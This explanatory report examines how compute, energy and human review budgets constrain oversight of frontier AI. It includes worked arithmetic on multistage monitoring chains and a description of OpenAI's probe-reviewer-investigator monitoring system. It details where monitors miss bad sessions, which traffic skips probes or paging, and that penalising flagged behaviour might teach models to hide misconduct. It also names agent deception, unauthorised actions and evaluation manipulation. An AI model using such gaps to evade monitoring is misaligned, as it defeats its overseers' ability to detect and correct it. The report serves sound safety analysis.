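# How compute, energy and human review budgets limit the oversight of frontier AI

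## What AI oversight consumes and who pays for it

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking what the system does and being able to correct or stop it. At the companies that develop frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable systems, this work includes software that screens a model's actions, staff who read what the software flags, tests before a release, and examinations by outsiders. It uses computing power, electricity and the time of skilled people. Building AI models and selling access to them requires the same limited resources, so how much AI activity anyone checks depends partly on budget decisions.

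### Basic terms

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Analysts measure it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or money, and often measure a company's whole fleet of chips by the electrical power it draws. Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numerical values inside a model until its output fits the training data or earns good scores. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which takes compute every time.

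A model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and many customers pay by the token (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*). An agent is a model that acts over many steps by using tools such as a code terminal or a browser. An agent fixing a bug may read files, run programs and rewrite code for hours, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Each step uses inference and adds something that someone might want to check. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is a run of the model, so RL uses large amounts of inference before the model has any customers.

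Verification is narrower than oversight and means establishing whether a particular output, action or safety claim is correct. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that an organisation can check to a stated standard with the compute, people and time it has.

The words "to a stated standard" are an important part of that definition, as figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate. In September 2026, the company published data about its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors, which examine a model's activity and flag what looks wrong, screened every action in advance and blocked about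 one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026) reports that people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

Anthropic had enough capacity for software to check every action on the platform, but people checked a couple of hundred cases in a month of a billion decisions. Full coverage by software does not show how many bad actions the monitors let through. Park notes that judging this from outside would require the monitors' detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat them.

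### Compute, electricity and skilled time

Compute is the easiest of the three resources to reallocate. In its share prospectus, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The same capacity can train a model one week and serve customers or run a monitor the next.

A developer's total compute is much harder to change. Anthropic links its current revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds that capacity, it buys short-term compute, usually at a higher price per unit. It also told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. The shortage probably extends beyond Anthropic. Emberson and Sevilla (2026) estimated in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster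 than the world's capacity to produce them. During such a shortage, a developer that wants more monitoring this quarter has to take most of the compute from other uses or pay a premium for it.

For oversight, electricity is less a separate expense than a limit on compute, because a monitor draws no power beyond what its chips use. Raising that limit can require a grid connection, network upgrades and new generation, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes, and such projects commonly take years. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Companies with enough money have still grown quickly. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of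 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI equates 1.9 gigawatts with the consumption of roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

Skilled human time is harder to expand than compute or energy. A person who can judge whether a change to a model's training code is sound, or whether an answer about virology is dangerous, has usually spent years in the field. Developers want many of the same people for building models. Higher salaries can move them between employers but don't increase their number within the budget year. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. AI sped up the writing of code there, but people still have to read it. The article refers to Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering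 that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the parts left at the old speed dominate the total time.

Developers can replace some human review time with compute by having a model read the logs, though this requires more chips. They can't practically do the reverse, because there are too many decisions for people to review. At ten seconds each, reviewing the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August would occupy about 17,000 people full time for a month, and ten seconds is very little time to judge a step in a long engineering task.

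### Four budgets

The developer pays for the widest range of checks: monitors on its own agents and on customers' traffic, staff to investigate what the monitors flag, evaluations (structured tests of a model's capabilities or behaviour), and research to improve all of these. It also pays part of the cost of outside checks. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Even if Anthropic paid those evaluators nothing, its own staff would still have to set up the access and answer their questions.

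A business that deploys a model in its own operations pays to check what the model does there. Its engineers read generated code before it goes live, its lawyers read generated contracts, and it may run a second model over the output of the first, which adds tokens to the bill. These checking budgets matter because there are many buyers. Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic alone. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that 73% of the large US companies it surveyed expect bigger AI budgets over the next year. Bigger AI budgets can lead to more output to check without including more money for checking it.

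An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests models or examines safety practices. It needs its own funds for staff and sometimes for compute, and it also needs the developer's cooperation, which those funds do not buy. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a high level of access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. Readers can therefore verify only part of METR's assessment.

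Governments pay for public bodies that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and for the officials who read developers' reports and enforce the rules. Both, like outside evaluators, are valuable largely because their budgets are separate from the developer's. A developer that spends too little on checks keeps all of the saving but bears only part of any resulting harm, while customers and the public bear the rest, so economists would expect even a company that takes the risk seriously to underspend. But the developer also holds the models, the logs and most of the compute, so everyone else who oversees its models depends on it for much of what they can examine.

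### The scale of spending

Four technology companies pay for a large part of the world's AI hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending plans for 2026, as of the end of October, at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. A similar count by the Financial Times, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, found $207 billion, up from $113 billion, with most of it spent on chips and server sites.

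These sums cover all the hardware, and the frontier developers use only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

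The best source on a single developer's budget is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026. US law requires such a document before a company sells shares to the public. The table gives the filing's main compute figures for the first six months of each year. Tom's Hardware used the filing to estimate the amounts for free access and for research.

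| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total in 2026, down from 44%, while training, research and internal use took about two thirds. Epoch AI had earlier used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, which puts R&D at about 60%. The categories in the two sets of accounts do not match exactly, but in both, research and development took more than serving models to users.

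OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and the estimates for it are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D had the larger share in 2024. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up less than half of the company's spending on R&D compute in 2024, with the rest going to research and experiments. It based the estimate on OpenAI's reported compute expenses and a separate calculation of what those runs would have cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* extends the finding to MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their finances when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. This matters for oversight because experiments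 are easier to scale back than a half-finished training run. A developer that wanted to free compute for monitors would probably cut experiments first, leaving its researchers with noticeably less compute.

The cost of such a transfer depends on what the chips would otherwise have done. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. That is an average, and the next dollar spent might bring in less. Still, when customers are waiting for capacity, a monitor that displaces paid use costs the company several times what the chips cost to run. If the monitor displaces an experiment instead, it slows research somewhat, and that loss does not appear in any accounts.

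### The undisclosed share

None of these figures lists oversight separately. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, and its published breakdown has no line for safety. Monitoring internal agents probably counts as internal use, and screening customers' traffic as a cost of serving, but this is a guess from the categories. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI separate R&D from inference, and final training runs from other R&D, but do not list safety work separately either.

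The closest figure to a safety share of compute comes from Anthropic's September measurements. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work, and the share was 12% within AI-led R&D. Soni adds that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If that week was typical and the R&D category matches the one in the table, neither of which is safe to assume, 6% would come to roughly $350 million in half a year, or 4% of all the company's compute.

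The share of compute used for safety also differs from the share used for oversight. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counts as safety. Alignment research tries to make models behave as intended, and interpretability research studies their internal workings. Both may improve later checks or reduce the resources they need, without checking anything at the time. Evaluation is clearly oversight, and so is the continuous screening of 30,000 agents, which is missing from Infobae's examples. The 6% may therefore overstate or understate the share used for oversight, and Anthropic alone produced the figure. Park reports that outside confirmation would require the company to publish its definitions of the categories and let someone rerun the classification on a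 random sample.

Spending on compute also leaves out some of the cost of oversight. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay may cost more than many monitors, but the accounts don't list it as an expense. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to bear such costs, which he attributes to a wish to look like a normal company to investors. If he is right, a prospectus is a poor source on safety spending, since investors may regard that spending as a drawback.

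### Compute as a measure and as a budget

Some laws use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which developers have special duties. Researchers have since proposed finer measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, including the capital share of R&D spending, partly to find out whether oversight can keep pace.

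In the other sense, compute is a budget that oversight has to draw on. A training threshold identifies a large model but doesn't determine how many chip-hours its developer uses to monitor it, and two companies above the same threshold could differ tenfold in the compute they use for monitoring. A proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, connects the two senses. It would set thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks, and developers that crossed one would face incentives to move compute and talent from that research into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

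## How a fixed budget decides what gets checked

A developer with a fixed budget of compute and staff time for oversight must decide how to divide it across the activity it wants to watch. It usually can't check everything carefully, and it would miss a lot if it relied on quick checks alone. Multistage monitoring is a compromise that runs quick checks on all activity and more intensive checks only on what the quick ones flag. Simple arithmetic shows how much compute and staff time such a system needs, how much it catches, and when it runs out of reviewers.

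### The cost of a chain of checks

Monitoring overhead is the compute that monitoring uses, as a percentage of the inference compute of the activity under watch. For a system with three automated stages, the formula is:

overhead = c₀ + f₁·c₁ + f₂·c₂

A session is one run of an agent on one task, from start to finish. Each c is the cost of running a stage on one session, relative to the cost of the session itself. Each f is the share of all sessions that reaches that stage. The first stage has no f because it runs on every session.

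The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text, runs on every session, using 0.5% as much compute as the session itself, and flags 4% of sessions. The developer also samples 5% of the unflagged sessions at random. A reviewer model reads the flagged and sampled sessions, using half a session's worth of compute on each, and refers 5% of them to an investigator, a more thorough AI system that uses three sessions' worth of compute on each case. The investigator refers 1% of its cases to a person, who needs 30 minutes for each.

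| Stage | Sessions reaching it per day | Cost of each check | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 0.5% of a session | 0.5% overhead |
| Reviewer model | 88,000 | 50% of a session | 4.4% overhead |
| Investigator | 4,400 | 300% of a session | 1.3% overhead |
| Person | 44 | 30 minutes | 22 hours of staff time |

The overhead comes to about 6.2%. Without the probe, the reviewer model would have to read all one million sessions. At the same 5% referral rate, the overhead would be 65% (50% plus 5% of 300%), and 500 cases a day would reach people instead of 44.

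The random sample accounts for half of the overhead but catches few additional bad sessions. Without it, the overhead would fall to 3.1%, but nobody would look at sessions that the probe had passed, so the developer could not learn from live activity what the probe misses.

Automated checks also take time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, puts a call to a strong language model at tens of seconds and a simple programmed check at a few milliseconds or less. It advises against checks that need another model call at every step, partly because they double the delay. A developer that wants to stop actions before they happen therefore has a further reason to start with fast checks, and may have to run the slower ones after the action.

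### How much the chain catches

A bad session is one in which the agent did something its developer would want to stop. It reaches a person only if every stage passes it on, so the chance of catching it is the product of the chances at each stage. If the probe flags 90% of bad sessions, the reviewer model refers 80% of those it reads and the investigator refers 90% of those it examines, the chain catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. The random sample adds less than half a percentage point. The total would be lower if the person at the end failed to recognise some real cases.

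Three stages that each look fairly reliable therefore miss about a third of the bad sessions when combined. Spending more on the later stages cannot recover what the probe missed, so even a perfect investigator would raise the detection rate only to 72%. Removing the probe would also raise it to 72%, but would take ten times the compute. In this example, then, the developer gives up seven percentage points of detection to save 59 points of overhead.

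Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one describes the bad sessions that reach that stage. If the developer had instead measured each stage separately on the same test cases, those rates would not be enough to calculate how much the chain catches. It would catch only 60% if the stages never missed the same case, but could catch up to 80% if they all tended to miss the same difficult cases. The developer would have to test the whole chain to find the actual rate.

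Testing the probe on live activity is slow. If 10 sessions in a million are bad, the probe misses one a day, and the random sample has a 5% chance of including it. Allowing for misses at the later stages, the developer would find one of the probe's failures about every four weeks. Planting known failures produces evidence much faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents work together, recommends adding synthetic failures and known-bad outputs to the stream of approval requests and measuring how many the human overseers catch under a normal workload.

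All these rates also depend on agreement about what counts as bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three AI personas stand in for human reviewers and label 125 actions by coding agents. Most of the actions were chosen to be hard to judge. The pragmatic persona marked 87 actions as safe, while the cautious one marked 45. A monitor could score well against one persona's labels and badly against the other's.

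### Why false alarms fill the human queue

Serious misconduct is presumably rare, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases. Suppose there were the same 10 bad sessions in a million, and the developer sent a single monitor's flags straight to people. A monitor that caught 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would flag nine real cases and about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would occupy about 625 people full time.

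The three-stage chain does far better, wrongly sending reviewers only about one harmless session in 27,000. Even so, only six or seven of the 44 cases they receive each day involve real misconduct, and false alarms take up about 85% of their time. If misconduct were ten times rarer, reviewers would still get about 38 false alarms a day but would see a real case only about once every day and a half.

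*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) derives a general form of this arithmetic for a different problem, in which AI systems generate candidate discoveries, verify them and train on the ones they accept. As new discoveries become rarer, a verifier with a constant error rate eventually accepts more false results than true ones. To keep the false share below a given limit, the error rate has to fall roughly as fast as new discoveries become rarer. In the monitoring example, keeping false alarms to half of the human queue would mean wrongly passing on at most about one harmless session in 150,000, and the chain's error rate is nearly six times that.

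A developer can move the threshold, the score above which a stage flags a session. A lower threshold catches more bad sessions but produces more false alarms. Turan calculated the best threshold for the 125 coding actions, counting the release of an action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy was to send almost everything to a person, but the calculation assumed a reviewer with unlimited attention.

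Turan then simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for a set number of cases and less reliable with each case after that. With a limit of 25 cases, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. Doubling the limit to 50 cases reduced these figures to 39% and 22%. Turan assumed how reliability declines instead of measuring it in people, and any steep enough decline will produce a result like this. The simulation therefore shows how extra referrals could reduce safety, but not when they would do so for a real team.

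### Waiting times near full load

Suppose the developer in the example employs three reviewers, who together provide 24 hours of work a day. The 44 cases need 22 of those hours, or 92% of the team's capacity. This keeps expensive staff busy but leaves only two spare hours a day to absorb uneven demand.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to teams that review AI output. If cases arrive at random times, the average wait before someone starts on a case is:

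wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × variability factor × average time per case

The load is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up. The variability factor is one half if every case takes equally long, and it rises as case lengths become more uneven. The first term rises steeply as the team nears full load. It equals 1 at 50% load, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Random arrivals come in bunches, and a team catches up in the quiet periods between them, but a team near full load has hardly any.

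Under Bartolucci and Vivo's simplification, the three reviewers count as one pooled team that finishes a 30-minute case in 10 minutes. With a variability factor of 1, the average wait at 92% load is about 110 minutes. If the number of cases rises by 5%, the wait grows to more than four hours. If it rises by 10%, the team receives 24.2 hours of work for every 24 hours it can do, and the backlog grows without limit.

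Congestion also changes what reviewers choose to examine. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer opens an AI draft only if the estimated chance of an error exceeds a threshold. That threshold equals the value of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss an undetected error would cause. A longer queue raises the threshold because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. With illustrative parameters, a shift towards riskier drafts raised it from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then let through drafts they hadn't read that had almost a one-in-three chance of containing an error, just when such drafts had become more common. In the model, this happens even when reviewers are neither tired nor careless.

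### Ten times the volume

If the developer's agents run 10 million sessions a day, the automated stages can grow with them. The monitors need ten times as many chips, but so do the sessions, so the overhead stays at 6.2%. Human reviewers now receive 440 cases a day, which take 220 hours to review. If the team still has only 24 hours of review time a day, it can handle 48 cases, and the developer has to decide what to do with the other 392.

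It can raise the threshold so that the investigator refers only the 48 most suspicious cases. At the same rate of misconduct, 100 sessions a day now involve misconduct, and about 65 of them would have reached a person under the old threshold. Even if the investigator ranked its cases perfectly, 17 of those 65 would no longer reach a person.

Random sampling is worse for detection. If the reviewers pick 48 of the 440 cases at random, they find about seven of the 100 bad sessions, so the detection rate falls from 65% to 7%. But a random sample gives them a fair estimate of how many referrals are false alarms, which a selection of the most suspicious cases can't provide.

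Delaying review keeps every case for later, but the backlog grows by 392 cases a day. After five days the team in the example would be 1,960 cases behind, or about 41 days of work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of developers and coding agents, tracks cases referred to people in the same way, adding new cases to yesterday's queue and subtracting the ones people resolve. In the simulation, agents also refer more cases as unresolved flaws build up in the code, so postponing work on the code can add to the later load.

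If the developer skips the human check, a rule has to decide the cases. Blocking all 440 would interrupt about 375 harmless sessions a day, and allowing them all would let the 65 bad ones continue. *SARC* requires each rule that refers actions to a person to state how long the action remains reversible. If reviewers can't decide within that time, the system has to refuse the action. A system that allowed it instead would nominally have a human check, but actions would go through unreviewed whenever reviewers fell too far behind.

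Human reviewers already seem to check only a small selection of cases. Anthropic's monitors blocked more than 21,000 agent actions in August 2026. Even if every case that people reviewed that month was a blocked action, they reviewed only about 1% of the blocks.

A developer can also maintain the standard of review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the work exceeds that limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. It then accepts slower operation or spends more on staff instead of reducing safety. In the example, the developer would need 28 reviewers to keep pace and 30 to return to the previous load of 92%.

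If the growth rates of workload and review capacity are known, it is possible to predict when reviewers will be overloaded. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, defines the load on reviewers as the number of outputs multiplied by the review time per output, and examines when that load will exceed their capacity. A team with twice the capacity it needs today would be overloaded after about 14 months if output doubled every year, review time per output rose by 10% a year and the team grew by 20% a year. Starting with four times the necessary capacity would delay the overload by only another 14 months.

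### Price, quantity and priority

A budget can prevent a check in three ways. First, each check may cost more than the developer thinks it is worth. The system without a probe adds a 65% overhead, and that expense alone would probably rule it out, even for a developer with chips to spare. With a cheaper method, more checks would be worth running.

A developer may instead have the money but be unable to get chips, power or qualified reviewers in time. If it suddenly needs 27 more people who can judge its agents' work, it may not find them this quarter at any reasonable salary.

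The third limit is priority, when an organisation has the resources but uses them for something else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical study of a shift towards artificial general intelligence, models a firm's incentive to underspend on checks. In the model, a firm has more reason to spend on verification as it deploys more agents. But if it bears almost none of the damage, its verification budget falls towards the lowest feasible level, however affordable the checks are.

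Each of the three limits shows up in the logs as a session that nobody examined, but they need different remedies. Probes that use less compute do little for a company that lacks reviewers. Training more reviewers also does little if the company would assign them to product work. The limits also overlap. If a developer says it has no compute left for monitoring while it runs optional experiments on the same kind of chips, the shortage comes from its priorities, even if the monitoring team has used its whole allocation. A claimed shortage of specialist reviewers is harder to dismiss this way, although some of the engineers who build models could review them instead.

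### Generation and verification costs

In the example, the cost of checking stayed constant while volume grew. Several researchers argue that this is close to the long-term pattern, because AI lowers the cost of producing output faster than the cost of checking it falls.

Avestimehr and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a system has to verify everything it generates. The number of candidates it can process equals the budget divided by the cost of generating and verifying each one. Suppose the budget is $1,000, generating a candidate costs $1 and verifying it costs $9. The system can process 100 candidates. Making generation free raises that to 111, whereas halving the cost of verification raises it to 181. They call this the verification-dominated regime, in which verification costs so much more than generation that improving generation hardly matters. The result depends on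 everything being verified. If the system can choose what to verify, they note, no general formula gives the best split of the budget, because the split depends on how well the selection works.

Catalini and colleagues use two cost curves to extend the idea to a whole economy. In their model, the cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of available compute and knowledge. The cost to verify it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the true result becomes known, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a bad investment. A task is safe to hand to AI only if automation costs less than human labour and verification costs less than the most anyone would pay for it. As compute grows, more tasks meet the first condition, but the number that meet the second need not change.

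The authors expect experts to become scarcer as well, because automation removes much of the routine work that gives junior staff experience. Experienced verifiers may also raise their fees faster than they save time. People therefore can't examine everything as deployment grows, and the authors conclude that "rationing and sampling is inevitable".

This model is theoretical, with no estimates of either curve, and much of its conclusion follows from its setup. Compute appears in the formula for automation but not in the basic formula for verification, so the gap has to widen as compute grows unless something else offsets it. Whether real checking costs behave this way is an empirical question.

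Some evidence comes from research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, cited in Bhati's *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). After developers had adopted autonomous agents, their coding activity was up by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. Bhati interprets the difference as a sign that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to the later stages, and uses "verification tax" to cover testing, review, security analysis, rework and the errors that still get through. The figures fit that interpretation, but integration, coordination and limited demand for new software could also hold back releases.

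### Cheap checks and AI checkers

One reply to this argument is that some outputs take little work to check, however hard they were to produce. The clearest case is a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, because a program can confirm that each step follows. Avestimehr and colleagues treat such checking as effectively perfect, and Catalini and colleagues count proofs among the tasks where people can trust a result without understanding how the AI reached it. If AI work shifted towards such outputs, verification would be much less of a constraint.

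However, the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses what people wanted to know. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose don't get even this automatic check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, accepts that oversight takes less effort than generation wherever a limited, well-defined check exists. Without one, it argues, the checker must be nearly as competent as someone who could do the work, as when validating a written proof. Software tests fall somewhere between formal and prose proofs. They take little effort to run, but Bhati reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed in a popular coding benchmark, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

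Reviewing an agent's activity raises both kinds of question. A simple program can establish whether an agent opened a forbidden file, but no proof checker can settle whether it had a good reason to change a training script, because that depends on the task, the instructions and what the change will do later.

The other reply is that AI lowers the cost of checking too. The worked example relies on this, since software handles everything except 44 cases a day. Catalini and colleagues allow for it in an extension of their model, where the cost of verification is the lower of the human cost and an AI cost that falls as compute grows. Compute then reduces the cost of checking work as well as the cost of doing it, so their pessimism has to rest instead on the claim that a checking model may share the blind spots of the model it checks. People would then see a high rate of verification while errors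 got through. This makes the cost of either model less important than how often both fail on the same cases.

AI-written checks can work well when something independent filters them. Bhati describes a system at Meta that generates software tests. In one evaluation, 75% of its test cases compiled, 57% passed reliably and 25% covered code that existing tests had not. A cheap automatic filter discards the tests that fail these criteria before engineers spend time on them. In trials across the company, engineers accepted 73% of the system's recommendations.

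Where a person still has to confirm the result, Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI drafts, however fast, relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing them, plus the expected time for repairing missed errors, takes less time than doing the task by hand. In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI: 30 minutes of review, plus 21 minutes because 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes an average of two hours and 20 minutes to repair. At that rate, a team with 10% more work than it can handle would have to use AI for about 61% of its tasks to catch up, and a team with 18% too much would remain overloaded even if it used AI for every task. The reviewers with 440 cases and 24 hours would need an AI that cut the average time per case from 30 minutes to just over three, including the time spent on its mistakes.

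## What automated monitoring costs in compute

OpenAI runs a monitoring system with much the same stages as the invented example of a million sessions a day. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), released on 18 August, estimates the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), released on 29 October, describes a later version of the system. Misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deceiving people or acting without permission.

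### OpenAI's four stages

The system begins with activation probes. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation a by a learned weight w, adds up the results and flags the activity if the total is high enough:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this last sum. For 10,000 activations, the sum takes about 20,000 operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) needs about 200 billion operations per token, ten million times as many. Real probes can be more elaborate, and moving activations around a data centre adds overhead, but the earlier example's allowance of 0.5% was generous.

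OpenAI said in August that its probes run on every token a model generates. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that produces false alarms. OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the October system, says the company does this because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment.

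Two large sources of activity, frontier RL runs and the internal traffic of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), skip the probes and go straight to the next stage. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag too much of this activity to be a useful filter.

The next stage is a reviewer model that checks an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted. On frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenAI is moving towards checking this activity at least every 30 minutes.

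If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the agent's transcripts from earlier context windows, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, which may need immediate action, and for misaligned behaviour that deserves study but poses no immediate danger.

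For sensitive workloads, including RL runs, evaluations and internal Codex use, a further automated stage compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of previous incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For other workloads, it can decide without this comparison.

In August, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system also pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full time, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitors surfaced the problem.

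By October, high-priority alerts typically reached staff within 15 minutes where paging was on, and some critical alerts paused the workload automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, can block a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

Training continues during these investigations, and pausing it would leave expensive chips idle. OpenAI also has a safety reason for keeping the investigations separate from training. When a training sample triggers a monitor, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged, because a penalty might teach the model to hide misconduct.

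According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other traffic triggers pages only during working hours, except internal Codex traffic, for which paging is off. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

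### What the 20% measures

At a 20% overhead, monitors use about 20 chip-hours for every 100 chip-hours of inference that agents use on monitored tasks, or about a sixth of the combined total. The 100 chip-hours exclude the calculations that update a model during training and any inference that OpenAI leaves unmonitored.

Some press coverage omits this distinction. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* refers to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to the work. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* correctly explains that OpenAI is not devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment, but its headline mentions 20% of resources.

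OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can estimate only an upper limit on the bill. If all of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, about $50 billion, went to monitored inference and the monitors themselves, a 20% overhead would come to about $8.3 billion over a full year. The real amount must be much lower, because the company also spends heavily on training and on serving customers outside this system. Every $5 billion spent on monitored inference would add about $1 billion for monitoring. A spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

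OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. Applying the formula for a chain of checks to two workloads, with invented numbers, shows how large the variation could be. Suppose a reviewer model uses 15% as much compute as each session it reads and refers 2% of those sessions to an investigator, which uses three sessions' worth of compute on each case. On the first workload, the reviewer reads the 3% of sessions that probes flag and a 5% sample of the rest, while on the second, every session goes straight to the reviewer.

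| Contribution to overhead | With probes | Without probes |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.5% | 0% |
| Reviewer model | 1.2% | 15% |
| Investigator | 0.5% | 6% |
| Total | about 2% | 21% |

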